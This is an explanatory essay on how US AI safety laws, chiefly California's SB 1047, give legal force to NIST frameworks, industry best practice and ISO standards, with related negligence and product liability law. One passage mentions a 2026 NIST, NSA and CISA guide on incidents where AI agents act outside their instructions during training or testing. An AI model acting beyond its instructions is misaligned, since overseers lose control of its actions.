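# Covered guidance in AI safety law: how statutes turn NIST frameworks, industry practice and technical standards into legal duties

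## How a law can point to guidance it does not contain

Incorporation by reference is a drafting technique in which a legislature gives a document legal effect by naming or describing it in a law instead of copying it out. Cities have long used it to adopt fire and electrical codes written by private associations, and American state legislators now use it for artificial intelligence. A state that wants developers to check their models for dangerous abilities can write the checks into the statute, or it can tell developers to follow what the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency of the US Commerce Department, has published on the subject. California's SB 1047 of 2024 referred developers to outside material that they had to follow, which it called "covered guidance". "Outside guidance" is a broader term for any framework, standard or practice that a law refers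 to but does not contain.

Legislatures point to outside guidance partly because they lack the expertise to write it themselves. NIST spent 18 months on its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and worked with more than 240 organizations, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, which is more than a state committee could manage in a session. An agency can also revise its guidance without waiting for a legislative vote. A third reason is uniformity. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey of state laws and bills for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls it nearly impossible to build a compliance program that anticipates every nuance of fifty states' AI laws. If those laws name the same framework, one program can cover much of what they require. But the uniformity is limited, because Fryc also found that compliance with the same framework carries different legal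 weight from state to state.

A legislature that relies on outside guidance gives up some control over the duty it creates, and developers lose some certainty about what that duty requires. Whoever writes the guidance can change the duty, and may do so for reasons the legislature never considered. NIST is now revising the AI RMF, and according to a notice on the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), some of the changes stem from a White House plan of July 2025. Developers also have to work out which text binds them, and a text written as advice seldom makes clear when they have done enough.

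### Government guidance

The government document that recurs in state bills is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Congress ordered it in 2020, and NIST wrote it for organizations of every size and sector, from a bank that buys a hiring tool to a laboratory that trains its own models. Its core has four functions:

- Govern: the organization sets policies, assigns responsibility and settles how much risk it will accept.
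- Map: it works out what a system is for, whom the system could affect and what could go wrong.
- Measure: it tests the system, before release and regularly afterwards, and keeps track of the risks it has found.
- Manage: it decides whether to go ahead, deals with the most serious risks first, and keeps the means to switch the system off.

These headings contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Most describe a desired outcome but not how to reach it. One entry under Measure, for example, calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". That tolerance is the organization's own. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and it asks organizations to define a reasonable level where no established guidelines exist. A statute that made this entry binding and added nothing else would therefore require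 developers to stay within a limit they set themselves.

Where catastrophic risks are present, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) advises organizations to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage those risks. It gives no numerical threshold for when a risk becomes unacceptable or when it is under control again.

Other dangerous industries do have numerical risk limits. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites nuclear power, where a reactor design must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The paper proposes that regulators set similar limits for advanced AI, and gives 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for the risk of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. A limit in a statute would need a method for showing that a model meets it. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail, but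 NIST lists the lack of agreed, verifiable ways to measure AI risk among the obstacles its framework faces.

NIST's companion volume for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. It comes closer to the dangers that frontier safety bills address, naming twelve risks that include easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and easier hacking. It also suggests more than 200 actions, by the count in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One is that developers, before they build highly capable models, draw up a plan for testing periodically whether a model may misuse weapons information or offensive cyber capabilities. Others are to set minimum thresholds that a model must meet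 before release and to prepare a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk. These are sensible headings for a safety plan, but NIST specifies no test or passing score and leaves each organization to determine which actions apply to it.

NIST also limited the Profile to risks for which there was already evidence in July 2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The Profile reported studies in which language models gave attackers little more help with biological weapons than a search engine would. That finding was about the models of the time, and a law tied to the 2024 text is also tied to that assessment.

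None of this material binds anyone by itself. NIST offers the AI RMF for voluntary use, says its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and lets readers choose among the categories. The US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up for advanced models, also had no regulatory powers (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). Its successor at NIST is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The wording follows a September 2026 executive order that has federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but leaves existing legal definitions alone for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

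In October 2026 NIST's center and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing, from building technical controls beforehand to notifying the government afterwards. The document is much more specific to frontier developers than the AI RMF is. However, a statute that refers only to "NIST guidance" leaves unclear whether a paper by three agencies counts.

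### What developers do

Laws also refer to industry practice, usually as "industry best practices" or "industry-consensus best practices". Fryc found that the state bills on frontier models use such general terms, along with "national standards" and "international standards", more often than they name NIST or ISO.

A law that refers to "best practice" can cover methods that no published text describes yet. A laboratory that discovers a better way to test models for weapons knowledge, for example, can start using it the same week. But bills often don't specify whether "best practice" means what capable developers do, which is a matter of evidence, or what experts say they should do, which is a matter of judgment. Under the first meaning, a careless industry sets a low standard for itself, and a small industry can change the standard by changing its habits. Under the second, somebody has to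 choose the experts. In both cases, much of the relevant conduct takes place inside companies that have commercial reasons not to describe it in detail.

### Standards bodies

A technical standard from a body such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, at least has a definite text and a date. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. The US member is the American National Standards Institute, a private nonprofit. Once the members have accepted a proposal, committees of experts write the drafts. The national bodies nominate these experts, many of whom are company employees. The national bodies then comment and vote, each casting one vote. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from countries taking part in the committee favor it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. The process commonly takes about three years.

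CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, also works through national bodies but gives larger countries' votes more weight. Its members must adopt each approved standard as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

The product of this system that legislatures know best is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and its sister organization for electrical standards, the IEC, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an organization's AI management system, which includes its policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and internal audits. Because these are requirements rather than suggestions, an outside auditor can certify a company against them. The certificate covers how the company is run and does not show that a particular model is safe to release. ISO also charges for copies, so a citizen may have to buy the standard to read what the law requires.

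### Four questions and an invented developer

Laws that refer to outside guidance can look similar but work quite differently. Suppose a company called Brightmoor is about to release a powerful AI model. NIST has published one final framework that applies to such models and a draft on preventing their misuse. Three of Brightmoor's five comparable competitors run a certain biological-weapons test before release. ISO has published a management standard and is still drafting a testing standard. What Brightmoor must do depends on four things.

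A law's effect depends on which material it points to. The competitors' test is irrelevant if the statute names only NIST, but may be central to the case if it names industry practice. A reference to "international standards" brings in the ISO management standard, which requires Brightmoor to document its procedures but does not specify how to test for biological weapons.

Different laws can give the same NIST framework different legal effects. One may require companies to follow it, another may let them cite compliance as a defense in a lawsuit, and a third may require them only to discuss it in a public report.

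A fixed reference names one dated edition, and later revisions do not change it. A moving reference takes whatever edition is current, so the document's publisher can change the legal duty, subject to any limits state constitutions place on delegating that power. Both kinds of reference are awkward for the AI RMF, because NIST calls it a living document, numbers its major and minor revisions separately, and expects a formal review no later than 2028. It can also be unclear whether a reference covers drafts. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against machine-learning systems and took comments until December 18. A developer who read "guidance published by NIST" during those weeks could fairly ask whether it included the draft. Brightmoor has the same problem with the misuse draft, which may be the more useful of its two NIST documents and may still change.

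The legislature can name the documents that apply, or leave the choice to an agency, an attorney general, an auditor, a court or the developer. New York's S 1169, a bill on automated decisions, would let the state attorney general designate standards besides the AI RMF. Most of the bills in Fryc's survey do not say who decides. Under such a bill, Brightmoor would have to decide for itself whether what three out of five developers do counts as industry practice, and a court could later disagree.

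### The legal effects, from strongest to weakest

When a law refers to outside guidance, the reference usually has one of five legal effects. The sample clauses below are invented. They mention the AI RMF or NIST guidance, but the outside material could be of any kind.

| Legal effect | Sample clause | If the developer leaves the guidance aside |
|---|---|---|
| Must implement | "A developer shall implement all applicable NIST guidance." | It has broken the law, however safe its model is. |
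| Must have a program based on it | "A developer shall maintain a risk management program based on the AI RMF." | It has broken the law, though a program may depart from the AI RMF in its details. |
| Presumption or defense | "A developer that follows the AI RMF is presumed to have used reasonable care." | It has broken no rule, but has lost a protection. |
| Must consider | "In writing its safety plan, a developer shall consider applicable NIST guidance." | It has complied if it weighed the guidance before rejecting it. |
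| Must disclose | "A developer shall publish whether and how it uses NIST guidance." | It has complied if it reports the fact truthfully. |

The two devices in the middle row differ in who has to prove what. Under a rebuttable presumption, proof of one fact establishes a conclusion unless the other side disproves it. Washington's HB 2157 would work roughly this way, presuming that a developer who follows the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 conforms to the statute. Under an affirmative defense, a defendant avoids liability by proving certain facts. In a related approach, bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product liability suits if they test and audit their systems "consistent with industry best practices" and file a data sheet with the state attorney general.

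Some statutes also mix the levels. Montana's SB 212 imposes a program duty by requiring those who use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework, but they only have to consider outside standards when they write it.

The rows are ordered by how closely each clause ties the developer to the content of the guidance. The practical pressure to follow the guidance may not match that order. A company that faces large damages may follow a framework in full to qualify for an optional defense, while a company that is only required to consider the same framework may do no more than write a memo about it.

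These differences would matter if Brightmoor wanted to skip its biological-weapons test under a law that points to industry best practice. Under a duty to implement, skipping the test would violate the statute if three out of five is enough to make it a best practice. Under a program duty, Brightmoor could leave out the test and defend its program as a whole. A presumption would help only if Brightmoor could show that it followed best practice, which raises the same question about the three competitors. Under a duty to consider the practice, an honest written explanation of why it chose another method should be enough. Under a disclosure duty, it could release the model without the test if it told the public that it had done so.

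## California's SB 1047: a duty to implement all covered guidance

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of very large AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed a heavily amended version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Its early versions would have required most developers to implement all covered guidance.

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to models of similar performance. The largest models of the time were thought to have used about a tenth of that. The bill targeted "hazardous capabilities", meaning abilities that would make it much easier to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the same amount of damage through a model acting on its own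 in ways that would be criminal for a human, or other threats of similar severity.

### The definition of March 2024

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, contained a definition of covered guidance that was still unchanged in the version of March 20. The term meant any of the following:

- "Applicable guidance" from NIST or from the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology.
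- Industry best practices. These included the safety practices, precautions and tests of "developers of comparable models", and also any standards or practices that relevant experts in universities or nonprofits "commonly or generally recognized".
- "Applicable safety-enhancing standards" from standards bodies.

The definition contained no titles, dates or edition numbers, which made it a moving reference, and it took in both meanings of best practice.

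The Frontier Model Division would have been the only one of these sources of guidance accountable to California. It would have issued guidance, standards and best practices sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks from models with hazardous capabilities, and these could have included "more specific requirements" under the developers' statutory duties. It could also have accredited private firms to certify that developers followed its guidance, and it would have charged developers fees to cover its costs. Because developers would have had to implement the guidance, it would have worked much like regulation. California agencies normally can't enforce a general rule until they have published it for comment and formally adopted it. The bill left open whether the Division had to follow this procedure, so a developer could have challenged guidance issued without it. The procedure does not apply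 to NIST, which is a federal agency.

### Certify or implement

Covered guidance applied at two points, both before training began. First, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, with a margin for safety and for later changes to the model. The developer had to "incorporate all covered guidance" in making this decision. If it decided that the model was safe, it had to send the Division a certificate explaining why, under penalty of perjury.

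A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model, but it first had to "implement all covered guidance", along with cybersecurity protections, a means of shutting the model down and a written safety protocol. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis written for a hearing on April 2, predicted that most developers would be unable to rule out such a capability because the model would not exist yet. The duty to implement guidance would therefore usually have applied. It lasted until the developer could make the safety determination, so it would also have covered guidance that appeared during a training run.

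The state attorney general could ask a court for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million excluding labor, the first violation could cost $10 million. A court could order a model deleted only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but the penalty had no such condition, so a developer could have been penalized for failing to implement one piece of guidance on a harmless model.

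### What the words required

With penalties of that size, a developer would have needed to know exactly what was on the list, but the word "applicable" left this unclear. The AI RMF is a voluntary framework for organizations of every kind, so it could be read as applying to every developer or to none. A court would probably have taken "applicable" to mean relevant to the developer's situation. But the AI RMF also deals with privacy and biased outputs, and the March definition did not limit NIST guidance to severe dangers. A developer might therefore have had to implement advice on fairness before it could start training, even though the bill was about weapons and cyberattacks.

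The definition also did not say whether guidance "issued by" NIST had to be final. This mattered in spring 2024, when the Generative AI Profile was still a draft. A cautious developer would have implemented the draft and then redone part of the work in July, when NIST published the final version.

"Comparable" could refer to a model's size, its abilities or the way its developer releases it. Suppose one company offers its model only through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and suspend accounts. Another publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. If the models are comparable because they are equally large, the second company must implement a monitoring practice that it cannot carry out. If the form of release also counts, each company could argue that its circumstances are unique and that no other company is comparable.

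Some experts regard publishing the weights of very powerful models as unsafe, while others think it improves safety because more people can examine the models. It is hard to see what would be "commonly or generally recognized" on that question. California courts apply a similar test to new scientific techniques, admitting results only when the relevant field generally accepts the method. But a judge can hear witnesses from both sides before ruling, whereas a developer under SB 1047 would have had to guess before training and risk a penalty if a court later disagreed.

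The word "all" was the hardest part of the duty to interpret. If NIST had advised developers to destroy any dangerous biological instructions that a model produced in testing, and a standards body had required them to keep complete test records, a developer could not have done both. The bill set no order of priority for such conflicts. "All" also fits badly with NIST's documents, which let organizations choose which entries to follow. Read literally, the duty would have covered every entry. If it required only a sensible selection, in line with NIST's intent, it was much weaker than it looks. A court would probably have preferred the weaker reading to avoid absurd results, but no developer could have counted on that.

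### Developers as authors of their own duty

SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of companies, and the "developers of comparable models" whose conduct defined best practice were largely the same companies. The rule was therefore circular, because each company would have had to do what the others were already doing. If they all dropped an expensive test, it would no longer be industry practice, and the legal duty to run it would end unless NIST, the experts or a standards body had called for it.

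The same wording could also make the duty stricter. The definition "included" everything comparable developers did for safety among best practices, whether or not it was effective, so one company's unusual and costly procedure might have become a requirement for all its rivals. It is unclear whether one company was enough. The definition refers to "developers" in the plural, while another clause of the bill, on whether a developer should have foreseen a risk, refers to "any other developer". The contrast suggests that the California Legislature would have used the singular if it had meant one company to be enough, but California's codes generally read the plural to include the singular.

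The duty would have given a company a reason to adopt and publicize a new safety test, since doing so might raise its competitors' costs, and it would have given the competitors a reason to discourage the test. If a company kept its methods secret, the others would have had a duty they could not know about. This problem was worse in the clause on foreseeable risks. Under that clause, a safety determination was unreasonable if it overlooked a relevant risk that another developer of a comparable model had already identified, even if that developer had told no one.

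As a partial remedy, the bill would have had the state's Frontier Model Division organize confidential meetings where developers could share their risk management practices without breaking antitrust law. The meetings would have helped developers learn what those practices were, but they would also have brought together the few companies whose practices set the legal minimum.

### The objections of April 2024

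A coalition of business associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued to the California Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody knew what would qualify as "industry best practices" or which bodies were "standards setting organizations". It wanted the state to wait until the US AI Safety Institute had finished its work and then consider tying safety protocols to the result. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the committee that the certification requirements were "unaccountably broad and hopelessly unworkable". It said developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm, including harms done by third parties using their models.

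Wiener replied that he had left the definition open on purpose because the field was still changing and it was not yet possible to specify all the right guidelines or the organizations that would write them. He also said that the bill's duties followed practices the leading developers had pioneered. That answers the objection that the duty was impossible to meet better than the objection that it was uncertain, because a company may already follow most good practices and still be unable to tell whether it follows all of them.

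The committee supported the bill's aims and rejected Chamber of Progress's claim that the dangers were imaginary. But it partly agreed with critics of the drafting, finding the language "arguably overly vague". It was concerned about fairness to developers, but it also said prosecutors would need concrete benchmarks to hold companies to the standards.

Supporters outside the legislature expected less trouble because they thought covered guidance would extend NIST's existing work and add precautions that any careful laboratory should take anyway. They also noted that prosecutors seldom bring perjury charges, and then mostly for blatant lies rather than mistakes on a form. This is a fair answer to the fear that engineers would go to jail, but a developer could face the civil penalty without lying. The bill did protect a developer that made a good-faith error in its safety determination, if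 it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. It had no similar protection for a good-faith error about which guidance to implement.

### Fair notice

Vagueness can also make a law unconstitutional. Under the due process clauses of the US Constitution, courts refuse to enforce a law that does not give people of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it requires, or that is written so loosely that officials can enforce it however they like.

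In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court applied this test to an Oklahoma statute that required contractors on public works to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the locality or face a fine or jail. The Court struck the statute down because employers in the same area paid different wages, so the current rate could have been the lowest, the highest or something in between, and because it was unclear where a locality ended. SB 1047's phrase "industry best practices" likewise ties a legal duty to what others in the trade do, and the practices of AI laboratories are harder to observe than wages.

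The Court did allow laws whose words have a technical meaning known in the trade, or a meaning settled by earlier cases. A developer's safety staff probably recognize many standard precautions, and a judge could hear evidence of that.

Courts also tolerate more vagueness when a law regulates businesses and the penalty is civil. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's licensing rule for shops that sold items for use with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can study a law in advance and may be able to ask officials what it means, and that civil penalties are milder than criminal ones. Requiring proof of knowledge or intent can also offset some of a law's vagueness. A business that challenges such a law as a whole must show that it is vague in every application.

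SB 1047's March text would probably have survived a challenge of that kind. Some of its applications were fairly clear, such as a developer's duty to act on a final NIST framework, and developers could have asked the Division questions. A challenge to a particular penalty would have been much stronger. If the attorney general had sued a company for not copying a test that two rivals ran in private, the company could have truthfully said that it had no way to learn of its duty. Its case would have been helped by the size of the penalty and by the fact that the duty to implement did not depend on knowledge or intent. The perjury provision was less vulnerable because perjury requires a willful false statement.

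### From "implement" to "consider"

The legislature changed the reference to outside guidance several times in less than five months.

| Version (2024) | Outside material | Developer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 and March 20 | NIST and Division guidance; industry best practices, including those that outside experts recognize; standards from standards bodies | Incorporate all of it in a safety determination, or else implement all of it |
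| April 16 to June 5 | NIST and Division guidance and industry best practices, if relevant to the risks of models that may have hazardous capabilities | Incorporate all that applies when claiming an exemption, or else implement all of it |
| Committee amendments of June 18 | Applicable guidance from the Division, NIST and "other reputable standard-setting organizations" | Consider it |
| Final text, August | Industry best practices, and applicable guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, NIST, a state agency and other reputable standard-setting organizations | Consider it, and take reasonable care |

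The April 16 version, by then renamed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), addressed some of the committee's concerns. The limit to models that may have hazardous capabilities excluded most advice on matters such as biased outputs. Developers no longer had to determine what academics and nonprofits commonly recognized, or find every standard relevant to safety. Another clause still required them to take further measures that were "reasonably necessary" in light of, among other things, guidance from standards bodies, but a developer could at least argue that a given standard was unnecessary.

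Two problems got worse, however. Removing the outside experts removed a check on the industry and left two government bodies and the developers themselves as the only sources of covered guidance. The bill also still required developers to implement "all" covered guidance, and by this version a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company complied with the whole section on developers' duties. The officer would have had to vouch that the company had implemented every item of covered guidance, although no one had listed those items.

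In June, amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) removed the definition of covered guidance and both duties that used it. The committee mainly objected to the exemption that had replaced the safety determination. This exemption let developers avoid the bill's other requirements for models they judged safe. The committee thought exempting some very large models made little sense when the bill assumed such models were inherently risky, and it found the requirement to assess a model before training it confusing. It gave no separate reason for dropping covered guidance. The amended bill instead said that developers "shall consider" applicable guidance in fulfilling their obligations.

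After this change, a developer could read a NIST document, decide that another method was better and use that method without breaking the law, so conflicting guidance no longer made compliance impossible. The Frontier Model Division could still issue guidance but had much less power over developers, who could consider its advice and reject it. The circularity also mattered much less, because the list of things to consider did not include other companies' practices. The yearly review of the safety protocol, however, still had to account for changes in industry best practices.

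The final *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which passed both houses in the last week of August, restored industry best practices to the list of guidance. It required developers to consider the guidance and to take "reasonable care" to keep models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, its term for the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. Courts already apply the reasonable care standard in negligence cases. In deciding whether a developer had met it, a court could consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol and whether it was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive".

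Other companies' conduct was thus evidence in a case and no longer a rule. A developer could try to show that the whole industry was careless or, more likely, that its own unusual method was just as good. The final text also made it practical to compare developers' practices, because it required them to publish their safety protocols, with redactions for such things as trade secrets and public safety. The March version would have required developers to match practices they often could not see.

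The consequences of a mistake were also smaller. The penalty was now capped at 10 percent of the cost of computing power alone, and it applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that forgot to consider a NIST document, without causing such harm or threat, might face a court order but not that fine. A signed statement to the attorney general replaced the yearly certificate under penalty of perjury. The bill also dropped the Frontier Model Division. The state's Government Operations Agency would issue the guidance instead, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

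### The August debate and the veto

Some critics were not satisfied. In *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), the technology policy writer Dean Ball repeated his objection, held since February, that the bill required developers to meet AI safety standards that "simply do not exist". He expected officials to fill the gap as they saw fit, and thought the state's guidelines would become rules in practice whether or not they had the legal force of regulations.

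Ball's first point fits the March text better than the version he was writing about. A duty to implement standards is hard to defend if there are none, but developers can meet a duty to consider guidance by considering the little that exists. His second point is stronger. A company that departs from the state's guidance and then has an accident will have to explain its choice to a jury, so most corporate lawyers would advise it to follow the guidance. Ball also regretted the loss of an idea he believed came from the AI company Anthropic, that a developer's liability for a disaster should depend largely on whether its safety plan was weaker than its peers' plans. The final text made the plan only one of several considerations, and he feared this would leave developers liable for any disaster, however careful they had been. That seems too pessimistic, since a court would still have had to find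 a lack of reasonable care. But he was right that no document or procedure guaranteed developers protection.

Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies, defended the bill in *SB 1047* (2024). He conceded that the requirement to follow "all covered guidance" left some doubt about what counted as compliance. But he argued that a flexible standard such as reasonable care suited AI safety, an evolving field without bright lines. Courts or regulators might read the bill too strictly, but he thought that risk had to be weighed against the risk of having no safety law. Werbach was quoting a clause that the Assembly committee had deleted in June, and his defense works only for the text that replaced it. Under a reasonable care standard, a court can excuse a developer that had good grounds for acting differently, which a duty to "implement all" covered guidance does not allow.

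Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, for reasons that had little to do with guidance. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

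Newsom cited the US AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance on national security risks as an example of the evidence-based work he wanted. SB 1047 already required developers to consider that institute's guidance. He also wrote that any framework for regulating AI must keep pace with the technology, which is the purpose of referring to guidance that is updated over time. His criticism applies more to the bill's thresholds. The state agency could have revised the computing threshold every year from 2027, but a model that cost less than $100 million to train would have stayed outside the law unless it was built by further training a covered model. The following year California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they use such guidance.

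### Brightmoor under both texts

Suppose a company called Brightmoor is planning a model large enough for the bill to cover and wants to skip the biological-weapons test that three of its five comparable competitors run before release.

Under the March text, Brightmoor has to decide before it starts training whether it can rule out that the model will have a hazardous capability. It can't, so it must implement all covered guidance. That includes NIST's final framework, and probably ISO's management standard if a court accepts that better management enhances safety. ISO's unfinished testing standard is not covered, because ISO has not yet set it. It is unclear whether NIST's draft on misuse has been "issued". The competitors' test is covered because it is a testing procedure that developers of comparable models undertake, and three companies are enough to count as "developers". Brightmoor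 must plan to run that test even if its own scientists have designed a better one. If it doesn't, and its model cost $200 million excluding labor, the attorney general can seek up to $20 million even though nobody has been harmed. Brightmoor's best defense would be that it could not have known about the test, but that fails if the three competitors have described it in public.

Under the final text, Brightmoor must consider its competitors' test and the finished guidance from NIST and ISO. It would be wise to consider NIST's draft too, since reading it takes little time and the uncertainty about its status then hardly matters. Brightmoor writes down why it prefers its own test, publishes its safety protocol and hires an outside auditor, as the bill required every year from 2026. It has then met its duty to consider the guidance, but it must still take reasonable care. If someone later uses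 the model to build a biological weapon, the attorney general will compare Brightmoor's protocol with its competitors' and ask the court to find Brightmoor's inferior. Brightmoor can answer with evidence that its own test was at least as likely to reveal the danger. Its written explanation won't help much if it really skipped the competitors' test to release the model a month earlier.

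## Negligence and product liability: guidance without a statute

A company can owe damages for ignoring outside guidance even if no statute mentions that guidance. Under negligence law, which American courts developed case by case, a person who sues must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of the standard of care and so caused the injury. The standard of care is what a reasonable person or company would have done in the circumstances. SB 1047's final text would have put a similar test into a statute, but AI developers are subject to the courts' test even without one. Lawyers on both sides can use frameworks, technical standards and competitors' practices to persuade a jury of what was reasonable.

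### The tugs without radios

The best-known American decision on whether a trade can set its own standard is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Judge Learned Hand wrote for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928, the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast. They passed the harbor of refuge at Delaware Breakwater in fair weather around midnight on the 8th. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey.

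The weather bureau broadcast forecasts from Arlington twice a day. Four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater that afternoon, partly because of a mild warning in the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard neither forecast, because the only radio receivers aboard were their personal sets, which did not work. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a report like the evening one.

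Only one coastal line supplied its tugs with receivers, so the owner could say it had done what nearly everyone did. Hand answered that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". A reasonably reliable receiver cost little and warned of dangers that a tug towing half a mile of barges could learn of in no other way. The court held the tugs liable. Hand gave no weight to a federal statute on ships' radios, because it required a transmitter for calling for help, not a receiver for forecasts.

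His language went further than the case required. He also wrote that there was "no custom at all" on receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not, and that a court could at least side with those who had thought them necessary. According to the trial court's opinion, also called *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the cargo owners argued both that the tugs were negligent in not anticipating the storm and that without working radios they were unseaworthy, meaning unfit for the voyage. The appeals court relied on unseaworthiness, so the case was not strictly about negligence.

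Later courts have still applied Hand's reasoning to negligence. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held doctors negligent for following a real custom among eye doctors of not routinely testing patients under 40 for glaucoma.

Hand later expressed the weighing of costs and dangers as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Under it, a defendant's duty depends on whether B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the size of the loss. If the burden is less than the expected loss the precaution would prevent, leaving it out is negligent. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but the formula shows what they have to compare, and it does not include industry custom.

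### Custom and voluntary guidance as evidence

A defendant can still tell the jury what its industry does. Hand himself thought that reasonable prudence is in most cases common prudence, and a jury may, but need not, infer that a precaution nobody takes isn't worth its cost. In a 2002 case citing *The T.J. Hooper*, the Ninth Circuit described custom as only some evidence of what is reasonable, because an entire industry may be negligent. The Seventh Circuit took the same view of formal industry standards in *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013).

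Injured people can also use standards that the defendant never agreed to follow. Fryc cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a South Carolina appeals court case about a child hurt on a school playground. The family wanted the jury to hear about playground safety guidelines that a federal agency had published as recommendations. The court ruled that the trial judge should have admitted them, and said that evidence of industry standards and customs is often "highly probative" of the standard of care. In a 2012 case against the cruise line Royal Caribbean, a federal court in Florida said more generally that advisory guidelines are admissible on the standard of care but not conclusive.

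An expert witness usually explains the guidance to the jury, and the other side's expert disputes that it applies. The judge decides whether to admit the guidance, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. Negligence law has no formal rule about whether a reference to guidance means a fixed version or the latest one. The test is what was reasonable given what a careful company would have known when the defendant acted. Guidance published after the accident therefore carries little weight as a standard, although it may confirm that a precaution was feasible.

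### Defective products

Under strict product liability, a seller pays for the harm done by an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it took "all possible care". Many states start from the version of this rule in section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A design can be defective because it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its risks outweigh the cost of making it safer. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning.

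Courts disagree about whether industry standards help answer those questions. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, a man fell through a mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed. He argued that users could accidentally turn the two pins that held the platform in place. The manufacturer's expert was ready to testify that most manufacturers used the same kind of pin and that the scaffold met federal workplace rules and a national industry standard. The trial judge excluded that evidence, and lawyers covered the certification stickers before jurors inspected a sample scaffold. The jury awarded $2.5 million.

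The court upheld the award. Justice Mundy reasoned in the lead opinion that compliance shows how reasonably a manufacturer behaved, whereas strict liability is about the product, and that jurors might confuse the two. The manufacturer argued that without standards a jury has to rely on the parties' paid experts or guess how to balance safety, feasibility and cost.

The manufacturer has the better argument when a standard is based on tests of the danger in question, since the results bear on how safe a scaffold is, no matter who built it. The argument is much weaker for evidence that most manufacturers used the same pin, because they could all have chosen a bad one.

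Most states admit such evidence, though the parties in *Sullivan* disagreed on how many. The manufacturer counted at least 45, while Sullivan counted 14 other states whose highest courts allow it in some circumstances. The law firm Faegre Drinker finds only one other state that excludes it, in *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States in Prohibiting Evidence*. Even Pennsylvania's position is not fully settled, because only three justices joined the lead opinion, and a fourth, who agreed with the result, thought the record inadequate to decide the legal question.

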